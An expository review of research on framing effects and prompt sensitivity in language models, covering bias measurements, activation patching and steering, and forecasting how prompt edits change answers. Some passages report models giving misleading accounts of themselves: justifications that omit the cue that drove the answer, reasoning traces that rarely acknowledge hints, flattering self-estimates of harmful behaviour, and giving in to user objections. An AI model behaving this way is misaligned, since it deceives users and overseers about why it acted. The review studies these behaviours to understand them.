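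Huang then reversed the order of the two answers. If the bias is 0.6 with "yes" first and 0.2 with "no" first, the average (0.4) comes from the word and half the difference (0.2) comes from the position.

The word effect still mixes the word "yes" with the act of affirming something. To separate these, Huang used the labels A and B and varied which verdict each one stood for. After averaging out the labels and their order, any remaining pull is towards the affirmative verdict, meaning a tendency to affirm whatever the question asks. The main contrast was between these models:

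| Model | Bias with "yes" first | Due to word | Due to position | Pull towards affirming, A/B labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning off | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning effort | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Negative values in the middle columns are pulls towards "no" and towards the answer listed last. (The position figure for GPT-5.6-Luna comes from subtraction.)

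A model that neither approves nor opposes could sensibly answer "no" to both questions, which would look like a bias toward the word. The last column is evidence against this explanation for the two Claude models. If they were withholding judgement, they should also have preferred the negative verdict when it was labelled A or B, but they showed almost no such preference. Their exact figures are less certain than the others because Huang could not decode all of their responses.

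GPT-5.6-Luna showed the opposite pattern. It looked unbiased on the yes-no questions but was strongly biased towards affirming when the labels were A and B. Huang repeated the test with other labels and at three levels of reasoning effort, and all 15 estimates were positive, ranging from 0.16 to 0.42.

Huang concludes that the ordinary yes-no test hides this pull. That could happen if the model is also biased against the word "yes", so that the two effects cancel. But Huang measured the pull in a different format, and it could be weaker or absent in yes-no questions. Effects don't always carry over between formats. For example, some models' preference for the first or last answer changed direction when the format changed.

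Reasoning reduced some of these effects but not others. In Sonnet 4.5, it moved the overall bias 0.70 closer to zero. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning reduced the position effect from −0.13 to −0.02 but did not clearly change the word effect. In GPT-5.6-Luna, the overall bias stayed almost the same, while the pull towards affirming fell from 0.42 to 0.22. A model may also not reason even when the setting requests it. For example, Sonnet 4.6 at low effort used no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of calls.

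### Why the same wording matters on only some questions

Huang also had the models rate each course of action on numerical scales, which gave a separate measure of their stance, θ, running from −1 to 1. The choices then fitted this formula:

p± = σ((θ ± m) / s)

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. The parameter m is the pull of the wording, and s describes how gradually the choice changes with the stance.

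For example, if m is 0.1 and s is 0.2, the model endorses the action in an evenly balanced dilemma (θ = 0) 62% of the time under one wording and 38% under the other. When it strongly favours the action (θ = 0.8), the figures are 99% and 97%. The wording shifts the model's leaning by the same amount in both cases, but in the second the model would almost always endorse the action anyway. This may also be why emotional stories barely changed decisions about loans, where a written rule settled the answer.

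A small average effect can therefore have several causes. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis and still showed little bias, so it seems robust. Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three, and according to the formula, its average was small because it was pulled in opposite directions. Opus 5 at maximum reasoning was so decisive that the strength of the pull can't be estimated from the data. Each estimate uses at most 18 dilemmas, so these explanations may not hold for other moral questions.

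### Separating a framing from a paraphrase

Another possible explanation is general instability, which *Framing Matters* measures with plain paraphrases. Hwang and colleagues built the test from 24,070 scenarios in four areas: moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. They rewrote the scenarios to highlight certain values, present one option's consequences as immediate and the other's as long-term, or describe an option more vividly.

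The table gives the percentage of decisions that changed, with the figure for plain paraphrases in brackets:

| Framing | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values | 39.9 (18.0) | 36.3 (21.4) | 47.2 (21.5) |
| Time | 30.2 (23.3) | 23.0 (15.9) | 37.9 (19.8) |
| Vividness | 17.4 (18.5) | 8.6 (11.3) | 14.0 (14.0) |

Vivid descriptions changed no more decisions than paraphrases did, so general instability is enough to explain those changes. Highlighting values changed about twice as many decisions as paraphrasing did, which general instability alone doesn't explain.

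The comparison isn't quite even, because the framings were meant to push the model towards the option it had originally rejected, while the paraphrases were meant to be neutral. Some framings also seem to change the facts. In one example, "a post with harmful ideology" becomes "a contested idea raising an open debate", which leaves out that the post is harmful. In medical triage, the time framing changed 78.8% of Llama's decisions, but a sensible decision-maker might also change their mind, because how soon a treatment matters is relevant to who gets it first.

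### Swapping part of one prompt's computation into another

Experiments on wording can identify a cause in the prompt, but not what happens between the prompt and the answer. In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied that process in two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B. In one prompt, they told the model to reason step by step and then pick out the correct options in a four-option question. In the other, they told it to pick out the wrong ones. The question, options and answer key stayed the same.

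Gao and colleagues added a new token to the end of each prompt. The token was not in the models' training data, so it had no meaning of its own, but through attention it could collect information from everything before it. They padded the shorter instruction so that the token was always at the same position.

They first compared the activations at this token under the two instructions. For each question, they reduced the activations to a single number in several ways and calculated

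d = average difference between the instructions / standard deviation of those differences

A large d, positive or negative, means the instructions shifted the activations consistently from question to question. In Qwen, the separation was clearest in layers 11 to 20. The same rule selected layers 21 to 40 in GLM, which has 40 layers, so "middle layers" describes the result in Qwen better than the result in GLM. Gao and colleagues chose the layers using 50 training questions, without using the models' accuracy.

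The swap was activation patching in both directions. In the selected layers, each prompt's activations at the token replaced the other's. The prompt text did not change, and the model then wrote its answer normally.

| Model and test | Accuracy, asked for correct options | Accuracy, asked for wrong options | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MMLU | 65.5% → 66.5% | 65.4% → 66.3% | 75.5% → 76.6% |
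| Qwen, medical questions | 77.1% → 80.3% | 74.4% → 77.5% | 78.1% → 81.6% |
| GLM, MMLU | 66.5% → 69.2% | 68.7% → 72.4% | 73.0% → 78.2% |
| GLM, medical questions | 75.9% → 76.8% | 73.5% → 77.9% | 78.7% → 82.5% |

MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and the study used 17 of them. The medical questions were in Chinese. Overlap is the number of questions the model got right under both instructions, divided by the number it got right under at least one.

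Higher accuracy can raise overlap by itself, but it doesn't fully explain the rise here. The figures imply that the share of MMLU questions answered correctly under only one instruction fell from 21.1% to 17.3% in GLM, but only from 18.3% to 17.6% in Qwen.

These gains are modest, and the scoring makes them harder to interpret. Gao and colleagues used two phrasings of each instruction and counted a question as correct only if both phrasings led to the right answer. Some of the gains could therefore come from better agreement between the phrasings, even if neither became much more accurate by itself.

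It is also unclear what the swap transferred. If the activations carried each instruction's way of approaching the question, swapping them should have made each prompt perform more like the other. On the medical questions, Qwen scored 77.1% when asked for correct options and 74.4% when asked for wrong ones, so the first score should have fallen and the second risen. Instead, both rose by about three points. The swap changed the model's answers, so the activations at this token can influence them, but it doesn't seem to have exchanged the framings.

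When Gao and colleagues replaced the activations with zeros or with activations drawn at random from the data, the replies differed much more from the originals. But activations from the same question should disturb a reply less, whatever they contain. A better comparison, which they don't report, would be to swap activations between two phrasings of the same instruction. This would show how much of the improvement required a different framing.

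The added token may itself be responsible for part of the result. Making the same swap at the last ordinary token, in prompts without the added one, barely changed the replies. The added token may therefore not be a good guide to how the models handle ordinary prompts, even though adding it had almost no effect on which answer they preferred.

It is also unclear whether this is a framing effect at all. Finding the correct option and listing the wrong ones lead to the same answer key, but they are arguably different tasks. A model that can follow both instructions has to represent the difference somewhere, or it would give the same kind of list each time, so we would expect separable activations. Gao and colleagues also found them when they compared Chinese with English instructions, and requests for an immediate answer with requests for reasoning first.

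A further test left out the added token and instead used the average difference in activations between the two instructions, adding or subtracting it while the model answered. Strong changes at layer 16 of Qwen reduced accuracy on the medical questions to 24% in one direction and 22% in the other, both close to guessing, compared with about 87% in a similar test without this intervention. Because opposite changes did similar damage, they most likely disrupted the model in general. Smaller changes did much less harm at most layers.

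### Why separable activations don't show a cause

Two wordings almost always produce different activations, because the activations reflect the words. "When should I leave?" and "When ought I to leave?" might have easily distinguishable activations in a model that recommends 9:15 in both cases. To show that a difference in activations causes a framing effect, a researcher has to change that difference and see the answer change as predicted. Other changes of the same size should have less effect.

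Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an example in *CogBias* of how the first step can mislead. They studied four families of bias, including stereotypes and a preference for the first option listed. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers, on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to determine whether a prompt encouraged a bias. Their first probes were right more than 99% of the time, but the unbiased prompts all contained an extra instruction to think carefully, and the probes had learned to detect that instruction.

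The researchers then gave both kinds of prompt an instruction of the same form, encouraging the model either to trust a mental shortcut or to question it. The new probes averaged 97.8%. This is a fairer test, but the instructions still use different words. In one, earlier examples "often provide reliable indicators", while in the other they "do not reliably predict" what will happen. A probe might do well by detecting the word "not". For stereotypes in Llama, the best layer was the second of 80, where the model has done very little with the text.

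The probes also predicted which instruction the model had received. This differs from predicting a biased answer, because a model could represent the encouragement clearly without its answer changing.

To test for a cause, Huang and colleagues subtracted a direction from the activations while the models answered:

h′ = h − αv

Here h is the original activation, v is the average difference between the two kinds of prompt, and α sets the strength. At the best settings, biased answers fell by 26–32%. However, random directions also reduced bias, and the learned directions did only 1.6% better. Directions learned from one family of bias worked almost as well on the others, reducing the bias score by 0.13, compared with 0.14 within the same family.

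Changing the activations changed the biased answers, but the particular direction found by comparing the prompts seems to have mattered very little. General damage to the model might explain part of the reduction in bias in Qwen, which lost an average of 19.0 points on other tests when the researchers targeted biases in judgement. It is a less likely explanation for Llama, which lost less than 1 point.

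### Removing a framing from the activations

Hwang and colleagues also applied the logit lens to the models used for *Framing Matters*, comparing cases where a framing changed the decision with cases where it didn't. The two groups diverged sharply only in the middle-to-late layers.

That timing is weaker evidence than it seems. At the last layer the logit lens gives the model's actual output, so cases with different decisions must look different by then. An effect could also begin in earlier layers, where the lens works poorly.

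The most suggestive words came from the time framing, where "immediate" and "instantly" appeared in Mistral. The values framing had the largest effect on decisions, but the output for it was mostly word fragments with no readable pattern.

Their attempt to reduce the framing effects, named VALIGN, is more informative because it changes the activations. It has three parts:

- A prompt tells the model to step back from the presentation and rely on its core values.
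- The researchers ask the model what values it uses to make decisions. They take a direction from its activations at that point and add it during later decisions.
- They find the four main directions in which time and vividness framings shift the activations, and remove those directions.

The last part uses the formula

h′ = h − Σ (h · vᵢ) vᵢ

where each vᵢ is one of the four directions and h · vᵢ measures how far the activation extends along it. For Llama, they tested the method with each part left out. The figures are the percentages of decisions that changed with the framing:

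| Version | Values | Time | Vividness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 39.9 | 30.2 | 17.4 |
| All three parts | 12.8 | 13.3 | 13.4 |
| Without the prompt | 23.7 | 39.0 | 31.1 |
| Without the added value direction | 28.7 | 12.5 | 13.2 |
| Without removing time and vividness | 11.9 | 45.6 | 32.5 |

Removing the time and vividness directions mattered for those two framings but not for values. This specificity, which was missing from the CogBias experiments, is reasonable evidence that the directions are involved in the effect.

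But without that step, the remaining parts made Llama more sensitive to time and vividness than it was with no intervention. Some of the benefit of removing the directions may come from undoing this harm. The table doesn't include results for the removal alone, which would be the most direct test.

The measure also has a weakness, because a model that always chose option A would never change its decision. A low rate of change shows consistency, which could come from ignoring either the framing or the scenario. A high rate could likewise come from random choice. This may have happened with one of the tested alternatives, an instruction to evaluate the situation objectively, where 51–53% of decisions changed, about the rate expected by chance.

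### How far the answer can move

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, look for a more general explanation in the mathematics of the network. Suppose two prompts with the same meaning produce activations h₀ and h₁ at some layer. Let Δh be the difference between them, and let g be the gradient, which measures how quickly the log probability of a given answer changes as h₀ changes. For small differences, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

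change in log probability ≈ g · Δh

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits the size of that estimated change:

|g · Δh| ≤ ‖g‖ × ‖Δh‖

The double bars stand for length. If either length were close to zero, the two prompts would have to give the answer nearly the same probability. Liu and Chu found that usually neither length is close to zero. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from near zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank, but the product still rose.

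A high limit makes a large change possible but doesn't guarantee one. Suppose activations had only two numbers and g was (0.5, 0). If rewording the prompt shifted them by (0, 2), the limit would be 1, but the log probability wouldn't change because the shift was in a direction that didn't affect the answer. A shift of (2, 0) would have the same limit but would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. The limit doesn't depend on the shift's direction, which matters most for a framing effect. The approximation is also meant for small differences, and it isn't obvious that 70 is small.

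Liu and Chu contrast language models with ResNet, an image classifier whose layers mostly bring pictures of the same class closer together. They argue that language models lack this clustering and spread equivalent prompts apart. However, they rescaled ResNet's activations to a length of 1, so no two could be more than 2 apart. They cannot have done the same for the language model, where they found a distance of 70. Activations in language models tend to get larger in later layers, which alone would increase the distance. Keeping different wordings apart is also useful in a language model, since it may need to quote or match the user's words.

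The tests covered 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 prompt templates and 500 questions from each of several datasets. Within each series, models with a higher average limit were more sensitive to prompts, although each series had only two or three models. In one comparison, typing errors shifted the activations most, followed by changes to spacing and punctuation, then synonym substitutions. The template explained more of the variation in the correct answer's score than the question did in every model except the two smallest versions of GPT-2.

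In a more direct test, Liu and Chu set the difference between the two prompts' activations to zero at a chosen layer, and sensitivity consistently fell. This shows that the difference contributes to the effect. But we would expect the same result under almost any explanation, because removing the difference at one layer leaves less of it to pass on to later layers. The test doesn't identify which part of the difference changed the answer, or why one wording favours a particular option.

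### Asking the model

A framing effect would be much easier to explain if models could say what had influenced them. They can say what they have decided. In the yes-no experiments, Huang also asked the models to state their decision in their own words, with no answers to choose from. Two other models read the 23,035 responses, and both found a clear decision in 97.5% of them. Whenever both found a decision, they agreed on which course of action the response had chosen. The decisions also largely matched the models' numerical ratings, with a median correlation of 0.87.

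A clear decision still needs an explanation, though. The best-known early test of models' explanations is *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 cues that favoured a particular answer, such as making "(A)" the correct option in every worked example. The models often followed the cue to a wrong answer and justified it with a plausible argument that didn't mention the cue. Across 13 reasoning tasks, such cues reduced accuracy by up to 36 percentage points.

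Reasoning models do better, but they still leave out a lot. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a suggestion from the user, and looked at cases where the model changed its answer to the hinted one because of the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in its trace in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Both models date from early 2025 or before, so these rates may not hold for current models.

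A trace can also mention something that had little or no influence. DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the emotional stories in its traces only to reject them. That account is believable mainly because a separate comparison showed that such stories hardly changed decisions.

A framing effect is harder for a model to report than a hint, because a hint is in the prompt, whereas a framing effect is a difference between responses to two prompts and the model normally receives only one. Suppose a model reads that 400 people will certainly die under one option, and writes that it prefers the gamble because so many certain deaths are unacceptable. That may be an accurate account of its reasoning, but it doesn't reveal that the model would have chosen the certain option if the prompt had described the same outcome as 200 people being saved.

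Showing the model both wordings doesn't solve this, because it can then see that they describe the same outcome and may answer differently than it would if shown only one. It may also recognise the disease problem and repeat the standard explanation about gains and losses, even if nothing similar happened in its own activations.

The model can explain a framing effect by predicting how it would have answered the wording it didn't receive. A researcher can check this prediction by giving that wording to a fresh run of the model.

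## Can the effect of a wording be predicted in advance?

Models trained for the task and strong general-purpose models can predict better than chance which edits to a prompt will change another model's answer, even for prompts they have never seen. But many of the edits in those tests add or remove information, so the results are weaker evidence about changes of wording alone. Predictions for a new model or subject are less reliable, because the same kind of rewording can help one model and harm another.

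### Averages, individual answers and new models

Suppose a researcher has written a new wording for each of 100 questions and wants to know what will happen before running the model.

The simplest forecast is about the average, such as whether accuracy will rise or fall, or whether more answers will favour the certain option. Prospect theory makes such a forecast for the disease problem, and it held for all six models that Chandramouli and Gernand tested. Such forecasts can still fail. A hint containing "more" should have pulled answers towards "more", but it had the opposite effect on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

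Predicting which answers will change is harder than predicting the average change. Changes in opposite directions can cancel out, as they largely did with the emotional stories, so someone could forecast the average perfectly without identifying any of the answers that will change.

Predicting a rewording's effect is even harder for a model or subject on which it hasn't been tested. For example, someone who has measured its effect on one model's algebra answers would have to predict its effect on another model's answers about law. The selection rule for rewrites described earlier worked on new problems, but these came from the same eight tests as the problems used to develop the rule.

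### Why accuracy can mislead

If a rewording changes 10 of the 100 answers, a forecaster who always says "no change" is right 90% of the time. Compare that with a forecaster who flags 15 answers, 7 of which do change:

| Forecaster | Changes caught, out of 10 | False alarms, out of 90 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says "no change" | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Flags 15 answers | 7 | 8 | 89% |

The second forecaster is less accurate but far more useful, because nearly half of its warnings are correct even though only one answer in ten changes.

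For this reason, researchers often use AUROC. The forecaster gives each case a probability of changing, and AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen case that changed received a higher probability than one that didn't. Giving every case the same probability scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1. When effects vary in size, researchers can instead use the Spearman correlation between the forecast ranking and the real one, which is 1 if the two match and about 0 if they are unrelated.

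Ordinary variation between runs also limits any forecast. A forecaster could learn which questions produce unstable answers, but not which answer a particular run will give.

### Predicting whether a prompt will get a correct answer

In *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025) introduced prompt sensitivity prediction, a task in which a forecaster predicts from a prompt whether the answer will be right. They took 11,469 questions from TriviaQA and HotpotQA, which is harder because its questions require facts from several documents. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral-Nemo wrote nine rewordings of each question. The researchers then ran every version and marked the answers right or wrong. Forecasters that needed training learned from 70% of the questions and were tested on the rest.

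The researchers tried asking the models whether they would be able to answer. They also adapted methods that predict how well a search engine will handle a query. Some of these measure how specific the words are, while one, BERT-PE, learns from examples. The ranges below cover the two answering models and, for specificity, four measures:

| Forecaster | Accuracy, TriviaQA | Accuracy, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
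| Always says "wrong" | 52–55% | 89% |
| Llama, asked whether it could answer | 47–49% | 17% |
| Mistral, asked whether it could answer | 50–52% | 37% |
| Specificity of the words | 48–51% | 53–57% |
| BERT-PE | 65–66% | 71% |

The first row is calculated from the paper's other figures, which imply that the models answered only about 11% of HotpotQA prompts correctly. BERT-PE's 71% accuracy is therefore lower than the 89% that always predicting "wrong" would achieve. It still has some skill, since about 21% of the prompts it predicted would succeed did so, nearly twice the overall rate. Llama, by contrast, predicted success on about 93% of HotpotQA prompts.

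The forecaster predicts only whether each prompt gets a correct answer, not how wording changes answers, as the task's name suggests. Whether an answer is correct depends largely on the question. Razavi and colleagues found that when a model answered the original correctly, it usually answered many of the rewordings correctly too. A forecaster could therefore score well by identifying hard questions, without predicting the effect of wording. A better test would compare rewordings of the same question, so that the difficulty of the underlying question stays constant.

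Some of the rewordings also change the question's meaning. One replaces "At which city do the Blue and White Niles meet?" with "At which geographical location do the Blue and White Niles meet". Llama then answered "Sudan's confluence" instead of Khartoum, which counts as an error even though the new question no longer asks for a city.

### Forecasting the effect of a deletion

In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) trained a model to predict how another model's answer would change if part of the prompt were deleted. Their main target was OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model. The prompts were mathematical word problems (TreeCut), factual claims with evidence from Wikipedia (FEVEROUS) and artificial logic puzzles (RuleTaker). Each deletion removed a single statement, item of evidence or paragraph.

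To measure the real effects, the researchers ran the target ten times on each original prompt and ten times on each shortened one. They kept only prompts where at least 70% of the original runs agreed on an answer. The effect of deleting a part s is

effect(s) = (c_original − c_without s) / c_original

where each c is the share of runs that gave the original answer. If the model answered "true" in 9 of 10 runs, and in 3 of 10 after the deletion, the effect is (0.9 − 0.3) / 0.9, or about 0.67. Whenever a deletion made the original answer more common, they set the effect to zero.

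The forecaster starts as a copy of the target model. Its input is the prompt, reasoning trace and answer from one run, followed by the prompt again. As with prompt repetition, the second copy lets the forecaster process each statement with the whole prompt already in context, here along with the trace and answer. A small added network then scores each token of the second copy, and the average score over a statement's tokens is the predicted effect of deleting that statement. The forecaster's input does not include the target's response to the shortened prompt.

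Levy and colleagues also trained a separate forecaster to predict reruns, meaning how likely the target is to give the same answer again to the same prompt. For comparison, they gave Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 the same prompts, traces and answers and asked for the same estimates. A simpler comparison used a single signal from the target itself, which was attention from the answer to each part for deletions, and the probability of the answer for reruns. The scores are Spearman correlations:

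| Forecaster | Deletions, OLMo | Deletions, Qwen3.5-2B | Reruns, OLMo | Reruns, Qwen3.5-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained forecaster | 0.731 | 0.653 | 0.571 | 0.740 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.690 | 0.522 | 0.308 | 0.267 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.672 | 0.417 | 0.305 | 0.224 |
| Single signal | 0.160 | 0.016 | 0.129 | 0.206 |

For deletions in OLMo, the trained forecaster's lead over Claude was only 0.041 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.068). Its lead on reruns was much larger overall but uneven. Claude scored slightly higher on the Wikipedia claims, with 0.607 against 0.580, and even the trained forecaster scored only 0.140 on the word problems. The forecaster had a clearer advantage in computation, using less than a ten-thousandth of the estimated amount for the two large models.

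Levy and colleagues conclude that the reasoning trace contains information about future behaviour that ordinary reading misses. The evidence is good for reruns, where leaving out the trace lowered the correlation from 0.568 to 0.316. For deletions, the correlation fell only from 0.723 to 0.714, so almost all the information useful to the forecaster came from the prompt and the answer. A version given only the prompt still reached 0.567.

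#### New material

The test prompts were new to the forecaster, but they came from the same three collections as its training data. In one harder test, the researchers left all the Wikipedia claims that involve numbers out of the training data. The forecaster still scored 0.565 on deletions from those claims, compared with 0.463 for Claude and 0.322 for GPT-5.4.

They also trained forecasters on two of the collections and tested them on the third, before and after a short period of extra training on it. The last column comes from the main comparison:

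| New collection | Before extra training | After extra training | Claude and GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVEROUS | 0.368 | 0.641 | 0.574–0.621 |
| RuleTaker | 0.446 | 0.661 | 0.601–0.649 |
| TreeCut | 0.650 | 0.846 | 0.775–0.804 |

On a new kind of problem, the forecaster did worse than general-purpose models not trained for the task. It did better than them only once it had labelled examples of that kind of problem. The experiments didn't test whether a forecaster trained on one model works for another model.

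Deleting a fact also changes a prompt's content, not just its wording. A model should change its answer when it loses a fact it needs, so a forecaster may do well mainly by identifying the necessary facts. Another experiment, which tested the effect of a hint in the prompt, comes closer to framing because a hint doesn't change the underlying question, though it does add content. After further training, the deletion forecaster scored 0.800 at predicting how likely OLMo's answer was to differ without the hint, compared with 0.768 for Claude.

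### Forecasting edits to ordinary requests

A user asks a model to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) gives whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, misstated the range in 26 of 30 replies, apparently because the names suggest a maximum and a minimum. After researchers renamed the two inputs "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30 replies. The program does the same thing under either set of names, so this is a framing effect in the strict sense.

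The example comes from *Would this change your answer?* by Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), who collected thousands of such cases. They had Claude Opus 4.6 look for odd behaviour in models' replies, mostly to real user prompts, and then edit the prompts to find the cause. A forecaster receives the conversation and a description of one edit, and estimates the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points.

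With Gemma as the target, GPT-5.5 had an AUROC of 0.819, Claude Opus 4.8 0.814 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.793. Opus correctly classified 73% of the edits that mattered and 74% of those that didn't. This is the best evidence here that a forecaster can tell which individual edits will matter on unfamiliar prompts without training on the target.

About half of the edits in the test mattered, which is probably far more than in ordinary use. If only 100 out of 1,000 edits mattered and Opus kept the same success rates, it would correctly flag 73 of them and wrongly flag 234 others. Only about a quarter of the edits it flagged would matter.

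The selection of cases made prediction harder in one respect, because the edits that didn't matter were ones the investigating model had selected for testing, so they were hard to dismiss. It also made prediction easier, because the researchers left out edits that changed the rate by 15 to 50 points and filtered out behaviour that shifted for no apparent reason, such as a story's heroine changing from "Sarah" to "Anna" after a minor rewording. Karvonen and colleagues don't expect anyone to predict those shifts from a property of the model that can currently be put into words. They report that their conclusions also hold without the filters, but such shifts are a large part of what people mean by prompt sensitivity.

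The scores also combine different sorts of edit. Changing "I'm hooked on being accepted" to "I love being accepted", which kept a story from turning dark, is close to a pure rewording, but removing an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold" changes what the prompt asks for.

The forecasters were no more accurate when given any of three tools that describe a model's activations in words, and one tool lowered Gemini's AUROC from 0.793 to 0.654. The descriptions usually covered both the edited feature and the behaviour, but those from the tool that Karvonen and colleagues examined most closely included a causal link between the two for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. The forecasters could look at the activations but not change them, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment they were trying to predict.

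### The same rewording in different models and subjects

Prediction would be much easier if each kind of rewording had a consistent effect. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities*, looked for consistent effects in five open models by rewording the instructions for 120 tasks in 26 ways, from replacing words to rearranging sentences.

Typical effects were small, with a median gain of 1.16% and a median loss of 0.87%. But changing the forms of words in instructions for summarising text improved Command R+'s performance by 23.6%, while Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B got worse by 16.4% and 16.1%. Someone who had tested only Command R+ would have predicted the wrong direction for the other two models. These results are among the most extreme in a very large set of comparisons, so chance may have exaggerated them.

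Wahle and colleagues tested whether a wording works better if it resembles the model's training text. They searched a public collection of 350 billion tokens for the closest match to each prompt, and found no evidence that successful paraphrases had closer matches than the original prompts. Some paraphrases may have helped because they were clearer. One replaced "Determine how people feel about this text" with an instruction to say whether the sentiment was positive, negative or neutral, which lists the possible answers.

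The models are from 2024 or before, but a later study of nine small open models, *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025), found similar variation. It introduced AUGMENT, a method for producing one specified kind of rewording at a time. The rewordings changed prepositions, substituted synonyms, switched between active and passive voice, or put the text into formal style or African American English. The study tested the models on BBQ, the stereotype test described earlier, and on eight subjects from MMLU.

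Averaged over all five kinds of rewording, no model's accuracy changed by more than about 2.2%. Those averages hid larger effects in opposite directions. Llama 3 8B's average change on BBQ was −0.12%, but formal style raised its accuracy by 1.92% and synonyms lowered it by 1.6%. Results for Gemma 3 12B also depended on the subject:

| Subject | Rewording | Relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
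| Disability (BBQ) | Active or passive voice | −7.3% |
| Sexual orientation (BBQ) | Active or passive voice | +3.1% |
| Abstract algebra (MMLU) | Active or passive voice | nearly −12% |
| Econometrics (MMLU) | Synonyms | +5.6% |
| Global facts (MMLU) | Formal style | −4.4% |

These are relative changes, so a fall from 50% to 44% would count as −12%. On a 100-question test, that fall is a net loss of six correct answers.

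The largest falls in accuracy also come from voice changes, the rewording with the weakest quality control. Chataigner and colleagues used software to reject bad rewordings and compared its decisions with human judgements. People judged only 43% of the voice changes that the software accepted to be valid, compared with 93% of the changes to formal style. Some accuracy may therefore have been lost because the rewording changed the meaning. Even so, the results give good reason to doubt general claims, such as the claim that formal wording helps.

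### Can models forecast their own answers?

A model might be better placed than other models to predict its own behaviour. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues trained models to predict how they would behave in hypothetical situations. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), these models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained to predict it. Binder and colleagues took this as a sign of privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about itself that an outside observer lacks.

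Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar comparison with their prompt edits. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 24,000 examples of how edits affected its own behaviour, and Llama 3.1 8B on the same examples. They also did the reverse. Neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so the skill seems to have come from the examples.

The training did produce useful forecasts. In one test, a user describes a dispute, asks who was in the wrong and gives an opinion. The model had to predict whether its verdict would have been different without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes every time. Afterwards it identified 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and raised false alarms in 9% of the others. Claude Opus 4.8, given the same conversations, identified 67% and raised false alarms in 12%. The training data had not targeted this kind of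 question, so the skill carried over to a new task. The same kind of training worked less well on the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, which still tended to answer no and caught only 11% of the changed verdicts.

Training a model to predict itself can also change its behaviour, so its training examples may become out of date. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that a trained model can predict its new behaviour better than the old behaviour it learned from, which would be a stronger sign of self-knowledge than good scores alone. In *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), however, the trained model partly described how it behaved before training.

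Without special training, self-forecasts are poor. Blandfort and Pawar asked models to estimate how often they would behave in certain ways under different conditions, such as giving up a correct answer when a user objects, in each of several school and university subjects. They tested 12 models or model settings, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5, on nine sets of behaviour. These are average correlations between the forecasts and what the models did:

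| Basis of the forecast | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's estimate from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's estimate after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's estimate for "capable AI agents in general", with the same questions | 0.28 |
| The measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself was no better than asking it about AI in general. It also produced more flattering answers, with lower estimates of harmful behaviour.

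The last row is relevant to forecasts for a new model. Other models' behaviour was a good predictor of which subjects a model found hard (0.83) and where it gave in to objections (0.67), but it did not predict some of the model's behaviour as an agent (−0.09). So some patterns carry over between models, including giving in to objections, which resembles sycophancy. These are differences between situations, however, and do not show that the effect of a particular rewording carries over.

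Telling a model to imagine the other prompt doesn't seem to solve the problem. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), models had to propose a small change to some data that would reverse their decision. When they were also told to imagine receiving the changed data in a new conversation and predict the result, they did so, but their proposals were about as unreliable as before, and many of the predictions in their reasoning traces were wrong.

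*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that models overwhelmingly failed to predict what they would have decided in a different situation. It addresses this by letting the model send the altered prompt to a fresh copy of itself and read the answer. This works, but it measures the effect of the change instead of predicting it.

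### Do explanations help others forecast?

A model's explanation could be useful to an observer even if the model can't forecast its own answers. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) proposed a test of this, called counterfactual simulatability, in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*. As in the test of reasoning traces described earlier, an explanation passes if it helps an observer predict the model's answers to related inputs. For example, "I misread the range because of the names max and min" implies that changing those names should prevent the error, which anyone can check.

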